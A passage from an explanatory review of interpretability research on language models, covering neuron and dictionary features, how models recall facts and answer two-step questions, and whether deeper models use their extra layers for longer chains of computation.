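loss = ‖TopK(E_t+1 ĥ_t+1) − z_t+1‖²

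where TopK keeps the K largest values (32 in this stage of training) and sets the rest to zero. The last layer's features learn to reproduce the model's output distribution, and training then works backwards through the layers.

To measure how concentrated the links are, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied each feature's output vector by the next layer's encoder and calculated the share of total weight in the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 Large the share was 23% for separately trained SAEs, 34% for CLTs, 37% for crosscoders and 55% for sparse-to-sparse features. Sparse-to-sparse training rewards concentrated links, so this mainly confirms that the training worked. Ablation is a more independent test, and on average over eight models, removing the most active sparse-to-sparse features changed the output more than removing those of any competing dictionary.

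Kaneko and colleagues followed the strongest links between features through layers 14 to 17 of GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Some attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. They have not traced these changes causally through every layer.

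### The return to neurons

Learned dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In late 2026, several groups challenged that view. Shone and Dunlap, in work for the Anthropic Fellows programme, studied what neurons write (their value vectors) as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

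Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which would not happen if each layer used its own code. They call this an approximately fixed basis. They read these outputs with the J-lens, which detects content tied to single words, so the finding may be less reliable for neurons that write signals only other components use. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neuron outputs can steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

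In October 2026, Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to neurons that start with one meaning and extend from it during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He describes the audits behind these figures as preliminary and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

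*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy. In a harder one, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron.

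inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity result comes from a single model. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. The share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

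Two further results concern Goodfire's measurements more directly. The rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps 7.8% of active neurons, but that figure omits an always-active expert that they left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead.

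These results are evidence against the claim that few neurons matter on a given token. They don't measure how many neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, a full explanation of one prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of them. CLTs use far fewer units, with 88 active features per token in Anthropic's 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues also found them better than neurons on all their measures of interpretability and graph quality. But their replacement model changed half of the tested predictions, so it is a much less exact substitute for the original model than a pruned set of neurons that raises the loss by 2.9%.

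Some positions fall between the two. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes MLP activations into groups of neurons that fire together. These groups matched SAEs on interpretability benchmarks and steered models better than SAEs did. The same neurons contributed to several groups, and broad concepts often covered the effects of narrower ones. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition in both places would create too much interference.

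### Fixed writing directions and changing features

Shone and Dunlap's finding concerns the directions in which neurons write, while a dictionary feature summarises everything present at one layer, so the finding need not conflict with the studies in which features split, merge or disappear between layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes (1, 0) for "French text", and a neuron in layer 10 always responds by writing (0, 1) for "the next word is *le*". An SAE at layer 7 learns the direction (1, 0). At layer 12 the stream is always (1, 1) on such text, so an SAE there learns a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), which is sparser than using two. Matching the two SAEs gives a cosine similarity of 0.71, as if the feature had turned by 45 degrees, although neither neuron's vector has changed its meaning.

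A feature can also seem to vanish while its vector remains in the residual stream. Later layers write larger vectors, so an early contribution becomes relatively weaker, and a dictionary that keeps only a fixed number of active features drops the weakest ones. This may partly explain why Lawson and colleagues often found a feature active at only one layer.

The direction that reads a feature can change with depth even if the direction that writes it stays the same. When Kaneko and colleagues made all layers share one encoder, the links between features were less focused than with separately trained SAEs. Suppose feature A is written as (1, 0), and feature B, written as (0.6, 0.8), first appears in layer 10. Before layer 10, a dot product with (1, 0) measures A correctly. After layer 10, it also gives 0.6 when only B is present. The encoder therefore has to change, for example to (1, −0.75),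 which gives 1 for A and 0 for B, although A is still written as (1, 0).

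## How models recall facts and answer two-step questions

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (ownership) and supply a fact that isn't in the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and arrived at three steps:

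1. At the last token of the subject, early MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream. This is called enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

### Evidence for each step

Attention knockout experiments, which stop the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions, show the order of the steps. They show where information has to move, while causal tracing finds activations that can restore an answer. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information stopped at one layer could cross at the next. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention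 to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject, even when the prompt puts them in a different order.

The researchers used the logit lens to read the vector at the subject's last token. At layer 40 of GPT-2, "Iron Man" produced "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2.

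Most of this information comes from early MLPs. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token in an attention layer's output at the final position matched the model's eventual answer. It matched in at least one layer for 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. In these cases the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word. When attention received the subject's vector from an earlier layer, before enrichment was complete, it extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

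Attention heads can also store facts themselves. In 30% of the GPT-2 extractions, the weights of some head directly linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

The evidence for enrichment has two weaknesses. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise, although the share kept growing in the last few layers, where the lens works better. The Wikipedia measure also counts associated words, and a vector that yields "Stark" doesn't necessarily specify how Stark is related to Iron Man.

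The roles of attention and MLPs in recalling facts also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention than in MLPs.

### When a model has a fact but does not produce it

If the final position works as a query, a badly formed query should stop the model from recalling even a fact it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two models in two stages. One model was first trained on each fact in five forms, such as "The capital of X is" and "The capital of X:", while the other was trained on the same facts only as statements. Both were then trained on new facts, only as statements. They recalled the new facts about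 equally well from statements, but differed sharply on the other forms.

Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the vector just before the answer. In the model trained on five forms, different requests for the same fact produced more similar vectors. Changing this vector could make a model recall a fact it had already learned or prevent it from doing so, and the effect carried over to other facts and to other relations, such as currencies. Changing the vector only while the models were learning the new facts also affected later recall.

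Closed frontier models also fail to produce some facts they have stored. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by Google Research and Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. This finding does not show which layers the failures occur in.

### Several weak routes to one answer

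Geva and colleagues describe attention as selecting the attribute that the relation asks for. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection happens by addition. They studied Pythia 2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and calculated how much each component directly raised the score of every candidate answer. Since a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they could separate what came from the subject tokens from what came from the relation tokens. Four kinds of component contributed:

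- Subject heads read the subject and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the final position promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The output of subject heads often doesn't depend on the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". The output of relation heads similarly doesn't depend on the subject, and patching the strongest ones did not reduce performance on average.

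Invented scores for three candidates illustrate how such crude contributions can give the right answer:

| Route | Rome | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

"Italy" ranks first only when the contributions of the two routes are added together. With only these three candidates, the softmax gives "Italy" a probability of 58%. Doubling every contribution raises this to 79%, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores, which also double. The model can therefore promote some wrong answers and still rank the right one first, as long as the right one gains more.

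Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to use this arrangement because several simple circuits need fewer steps of composition than one precise lookup. If so, recalling a single fact may take fewer layers than the three-step account implies. But their dataset was small and handwritten, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

The direction of these routes may partly explain the reversal curse, a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A". Training on "A is B" strengthens enrichment at A and the heads that read A and output B, but neither helps when the prompt gives B and asks for A. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

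### Facts spread over many neurons

If several routes lead to an answer, removing one should rarely erase the fact. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong in their November 2026 study. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it.

Even when a neuron's role is easy to interpret, switching it off to remove one fact may affect others. For example, switching off the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author could weaken two unrelated facts.

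In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared its attribution graphs before and after. The learned features whose role changed included some for the history and geography of the two places. Altering one feature rarely moved an answer's score, because each concept was split across several features. Altering the top 5% of the selected features together, at the most effective strength, substantially lowered the original answer's score. Altering the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer worked about as well.

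### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some questions require two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

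In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin".

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The two parts of the question therefore affected the answer separately.

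In the most direct test of the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated California features, which they had found by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the same prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap shows that the model uses its representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't measure how much the Texas step contributes in an ordinary run, when the shortcut also favours "Austin", because a strong enough intervention can override the shortcut even if it normally provides much of the support for that answer. The subject heads in Pythia suggest one way a shortcut could operate. One head could promote words associated with Dallas, including "Austin", while another promotes capitals, and their combined effect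 would favour "Austin" without any representation of Texas. Nobody has shown that the shortcut in Haiku works this way.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example because it worked well. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example therefore shows that two-step recall occurs in this model, but not how common it is.

### Why the second lookup can come too late

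In the three-step account, early MLPs retrieve facts about the subject named in the prompt. A two-step question doesn't name the subject of the second fact. If it asks about the state containing Dallas, for example, the model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before it can look up anything about Texas. The second lookup therefore has to happen in later layers, which must also store the second fact.

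Suppose a 12-layer model stores "Imagine was performed by John Lennon" and "John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono" only in the MLP of layer 4. It can answer a question about either fact alone. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", layer 4 produces Lennon, but the MLP that stores the fact about his spouse has already run. To answer, the model would need to store the spouse fact again in a later layer. Knowledge editing that changes one copy of this fact may then leave the other intact.

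Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six open models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions a model could still answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter would miss shortcuts that contribute to the answer but aren't enough on their own. They then compared questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite being able to recall both facts separately.

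They used Patchscopes to find when the intermediate entity appeared. This method copies a vector into a different prompt, which pairs names with short descriptions, and has the model generate a description of what the vector represents. Lennon became readable at the last token of "Imagine" in early layers, and Yoko Ono at the last token of the prompt in later ones. The table gives the average first layer for each, and the results of a repair the researchers tried on the questions the models had got wrong.

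| Model | Layers | Intermediate entity, answered correctly | Intermediate entity, answered wrongly | Final answer, answered correctly | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
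| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

The order was as expected in every model. The intermediate entity appeared later in failures than in successes in some models, by three layers in Llama 3 8B and about two in Llama 3 70B, but slightly earlier in two of the six. A late first lookup can therefore explain only some of the errors.

Patchscopes also found the correct final answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The models may have retrieved the second fact without outputting it, or they may have completed the lookup only in the second prompt, where Patchscopes passes the vector through further layers. The test is also lenient, since it tries many layers and counts a success if any of three generated texts names the entity.

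Attention knockout gives some causal support. Biran and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the last token of "Imagine", seven layers at a time. They also used two ways of reading the activations. In 71% to 97% of cases, at least one of the three methods detected important information passing between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, so the knockout results alone may be weaker.

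### Copying a late activation back to an earlier layer

If later layers lack the second fact, returning the intermediate result to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.

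Biran and colleagues tried back-patching at the end of "Imagine" and at the end of the whole prompt, for all pairs of layers. Depending on the model and position, at least one pair produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. The success rate is high partly because they counted a question as repaired if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which will help, so they don't present back-patching as a practical method.

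The repairs are still informative, because the saved vector comes from the model's own failed run and nobody supplied the missing entity. In Llama 2 13B, repairs at the end of the prompt worked best when they moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one. This fits the idea that lower layers hold facts that upper layers lack, but a simpler explanation is that the model could have just needed more layers to finish the computation. Disabling the early MLPs' factual contributions during the second run would help separate these explanations.

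Written reasoning avoids the problem in a similar way. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the first layer as new input, and every layer can process it again. Biran and colleagues expect prompting for written steps to be far more effective than back-patching.

### Two-step recall in newer models

Recent closed models can answer many such questions without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that chain two or three real-world facts. It also tested the effect of adding filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300), which give the model more positions to compute at but no information about the question.

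| Model | Two facts | Two facts with filler | Three facts | Three facts with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, so its scores rely on a workaround in which the tester supplied the start of the model's response.

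Filler adds room for parallel work but doesn't lengthen the chain of steps. At any layer, a later position can read only what earlier positions had computed before that layer, so a result from layer 30 can't return to layer 5 unless the model writes it out as a word. The gains from filler suggest that some failures have a cause other than a shortage of layers. Filler might help by letting several positions attempt the same lookup, or repeating the question might let the model process "Dallas" with the whole question already in context. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these possibilities, or between two-step recall and shortcuts.

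*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides better evidence that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses intermediate steps. Lens interventions that swapped or suppressed those steps changed the model's answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

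The failures that Biran and colleagues found in open models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often current frontier models fail. A model still has to identify Texas before it can use that result to find Austin, but the published results don't establish how newer models leave enough layers for the second lookup. Newer models might finish the first lookup earlier, store more facts in later layers, or have more layers left after the first lookup.

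## Whether deeper models compute longer chains of steps

A layer can build on a result only if an earlier layer has produced it, so a model with 80 layers can compute a longer chain of dependent steps than one with 12. But the deeper model may not learn to do so, and its extra layers could instead do the same kind of work as a shallower model in smaller steps.

### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that chains the induction rule. The k-hop task applies the rule k times, each time starting from the token that the last hop found. Take the text

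b a e b c a b e b d e a

The most recent "a" before the final one is at position 6, and "b" follows it, so one hop gives "b". That "b" is at position 7. The nearest earlier "b" is at position 4, and "c" follows it, so two hops give "c".

Eight hops seem to need at least eight layers. However, Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention head per layer can solve the task with

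L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For k = 8 the logarithm is 3, so five layers are enough. A doubling scheme gives the same count:

1. Layers 1 and 2 form an ordinary induction circuit. Every position now holds a pointer to the place one hop away, along with the token there.
2. In layer 3, each position attends to the place it points to and copies the pointer and token stored there. It now points two hops away.
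3. In layer 4, the same operation turns two-hop pointers into four-hop pointers.
4. In layer 5, it turns four-hop pointers into eight-hop pointers, and the token that comes with the pointer is the answer.

By this formula, 1,024 hops take only 12 layers. The proof allows each position to apply any function to its own vector, so it shows that a model of this depth can do the task, but not that training will produce one. Sanford and colleagues also show that depth must grow with log k in models that are narrow relative to k, if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. A one-layer model can instead write out intermediate tokens, but this is much slower because it needs at least k of them unless it is very large.

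Small trained models nearly matched the theory. On texts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8 and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched intermediate pointers like those described above.

Doubling works because every link of the chain is in the prompt, so each position can look up its own link before the model has computed which links are needed. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" doesn't mention John Lennon, so no position can look up his spouse before the model has identified him as the performer. The logarithmic result therefore doesn't apply directly to facts stored in the weights.

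### A change halfway through the network

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for chains of computation in trained models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. Earlier deletion experiments had measured the damage to the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues also measured how skipping a layer s changes what each later layer l adds to the stream:

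effect of s on l = ‖cₗ − c̄ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

Here cₗ is the vector that layer l adds in the intact run, and c̄ₗ is what it adds when the model skips layer s. The measure is the largest value over positions and prompts, so that a layer that rarely matters still counts.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although these layers were about as important for the final prediction. The late layers thus seem to make useful contributions that depend little on one another. A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, so the second half rarely produces results that later tokens use.

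Other measurements changed at about the same depth. In the first half of the model, most layers' outputs pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that these layers remove information. In the second half, most outputs pointed partly along the stream. Layer outputs also became smaller relative to the stream, and logit-lens readouts began to approach the final prediction.

If difficult questions need longer chains, they should rely more on late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

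d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the average effect of skipping layer l on the processing of later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of facts a question chained together, or with the rated difficulty of mathematics problems. They used 20 examples at each level.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the larger model used its first 28 layers like the smaller one and the rest for new computations, layers with the same number should match best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

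That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The maps' error depends on the whole activation vector, so new content that occupies a small part of the vector would barely change the error. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, lens content occupied only a small part of the vector but strongly affected answers.

### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They included versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. Effective depth is the layer at which a model seems to switch from computing new features to refining its prediction, and they located it in three ways:

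- Cosine: the layers' outputs change from opposing the stream to reinforcing it.
- Lens distance: the KL divergence between the logit lens's output and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
- Lens overlap: the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's own top five first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives effective depth on school mathematics problems as a share of all layers.

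| Model | Layers | Cosine | Lens distance | Lens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| The same, with reasoning training | 28 | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| The same, with reasoning training | 28 | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| The same, with reasoning training | 48 | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |
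| The same, with reasoning training | 64 | 67% | 88% | 92% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same across model sizes, and that neither reasoning training nor harder tasks increase it. On this view, reasoning models do better because they generate more text rather than compute more deeply at each token.

The two largest models fit the claim about reasoning training well. The claim about size fits the data less closely, since the cosine measure ranges from 43% to 73% among models without reasoning training. The 7% looks like a failure of the measure, because the same model scored 75% on a language task and 89% on contest mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The share of layers that only refine predictions also depends on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it is about a quarter by the cosine measure and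 6% by lens overlap.

### Loss and the number of layers

If deeper models mostly repeat similar work, the benefit of each added layer should shrink in a regular way. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula to about 200 results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

loss = a/m^0.98 + b/ℓ^1.2 + c/D^0.30 + L₀

Here m is the model's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model was. The exponent for depth has an uncertainty of ±0.3, so it is compatible with 1. If it is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

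Averaging across layers would produce this pattern. If each of ℓ layers makes a similar estimate with an independent error of variance σ², the average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises in proportion to the squared error, so the excess loss from this error also falls as 1/ℓ. If it is 0.08 nats with 20 layers, it is 0.04 nats with 40.

Liu and colleagues compared averaging with two alternatives. One is that each layer builds more abstract features from those of earlier layers. The representations of simple tokens should then stop changing early, but in Pythia 410M the middle layers rotated the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions the team checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the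 number of layers.

The other alternative is that layers take small steps along a smooth path. If so, neighbouring layers should move the residual stream in similar directions, but their updates were only weakly correlated. The inverse law alone could not have ruled this out, because toy networks that learned to imitate a smooth process also had a depth exponent near 1 early in training, before it rose to about 3.

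These results describe the typical token, so rare tokens that need a long chain of steps would barely affect them. Liu and colleagues note that the first and last layers behave differently from the middle ones, and that averaging may coexist with composition.

### Harder predictions and longer stories

Other studies found that how models use depth does vary with the task. Gupta and colleagues studied four open models and describe how the models predict tokens as guess-then-refine. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses after the first layer, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these guesses, though some of the guesses may reflect only the lens's constant vector.

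In an experiment that didn't depend on a lens, they copied the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question, whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative", into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D after a copy in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy in a later one. The activation at the answer position therefore comes to determine the set of options partway through the network. The evidence that the model chooses between them afterwards comes from the lens, whose top option on multiple-choice questions kept changing in later layers.

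Gupta and colleagues also found that punctuation and function words such as "the" settled in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In multi-token answers such as "New York City", the first token settled in the deepest layer. Once the model has output "New", a simple association is enough to suggest "York". These results show that easy predictions need fewer layers, but not that hard ones need a longer chain of steps.

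*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of the chain by using stories that link people through 2 to 10 family relations. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer is a single token, so the model has to work it out without writing any steps.

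In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and answered poorly. Activation patching showed that in longer stories, information about a relation generally began to move from its own word to other positions in earlier layers, which would leave more layers for combining it. But longer stories also contain more text, so the change may not be due to the number of steps alone.

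The effect of fine-tuning depended on how much of the model it could change. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating all the weights or by making small, restricted updates to the attention weights (a method called LoRA). Both versions learned the task, and patching showed that both used more layers to combine information in longer stories. But the correct answer became readable at later layers for longer stories only in the fully fine-tuned models.

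Full training also destroyed the models' general language ability, and the fully trained models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations. The models with restricted updates kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had used all their layers for the story lengths they were trained on, leaving none for longer stories.

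### What the depth measures count

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. Suppose a harder question delays one decisive token from layer 20 to layer 28 and leaves 49 other tokens unchanged. The average over all 50 rises by only 0.16 layers. Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed differences for this reason, and because they defined difficulty more loosely.

The depth score can also miss additional steps. If an easy question relies equally on layers 5 and 20, and a harder one on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, both score 12.5. The score also counts only effects on tokens after the next one. It would therefore miss a model looking up Austin in its late layers at the last position of the Dallas question, because the model would use that result to choose the next token. Even if longer chains did shift computation deeper, the change could be tiny. By Sanford and colleagues' formula,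 going from two hops to four adds one layer, or about 1% of the layers in Llama 3.1 70B.

Lens measurements can also overstate the number of steps. If a model is less certain about harder questions, the right answer may take more layers to become the top prediction, even when the number of dependent steps is the same. A better test would change the result of one step and check whether the next step, in a later layer, changes with it. The Texas and California swap did this for two steps, but the studies of effective depth did not test chains of different lengths this way.

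### Why late layers do little, and how to change it

One likely cause is layer normalisation, which makes all layers write vectors of about the same length before training, while the residual stream keeps growing. Suppose every layer writes a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After 4 layers the stream has length 2, and the next layer turns it by 27 degrees. After 64 layers it has length 8, and the next layer turns it by only 7 degrees. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

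This weakness of late layers is known as the curse of depth. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of countering it. A grown model starts shallow, and its developers repeatedly duplicate middle layers during training. The duplicated layers can then develop separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times. The table shows some of the results for models that run 24 layers per token and are as wide as a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model.

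| Model | Distinct layers | Simple reasoning tasks | Mathematics word problems | Factual questions without a source text (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 34.6% | 13.6% | 18.6 |
| Grown (best method) | 24 | 48.0% | 18.2% | 19.1 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 4 | 33.8% | 3.4% | 15.1 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 12 | 41.2% | 3.3% | 15.3 |
| 4 layers, then 4 run 4 times, then 4 | 12 | 39.9% | 6.9% | 17.0 |

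The simple reasoning tasks include following variable assignments, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a. The grown model did best on all three measures and needed about 80% of the ordinary model's training compute. Looping helped on the simple reasoning tasks when the model had 12 distinct layers, but every looped model did worse on word problems and factual questions. In principle, looping could help with two-step recall, because a fact stored in the repeated block is available again on the next pass. But a model with fewer distinct layers has fewer weights to store facts in.

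Kapl and colleagues examined one grown model and two looped models more closely. In all three, later layers changed the predictions more than they did in the ordinary model, and the stream grew more slowly. Better reasoning accompanied greater use of late layers, but the comparison doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The training data probably matters too. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial mathematics problems, even ordinary transformers used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in models that shared layers, and strongest when they did not have to predict the questions' unpredictable wording during training. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on such problems mostly failed to produce the effect. Transformers therefore don't have to compute to a fixed depth, but this may be hard to change after general training.

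### Closed frontier models

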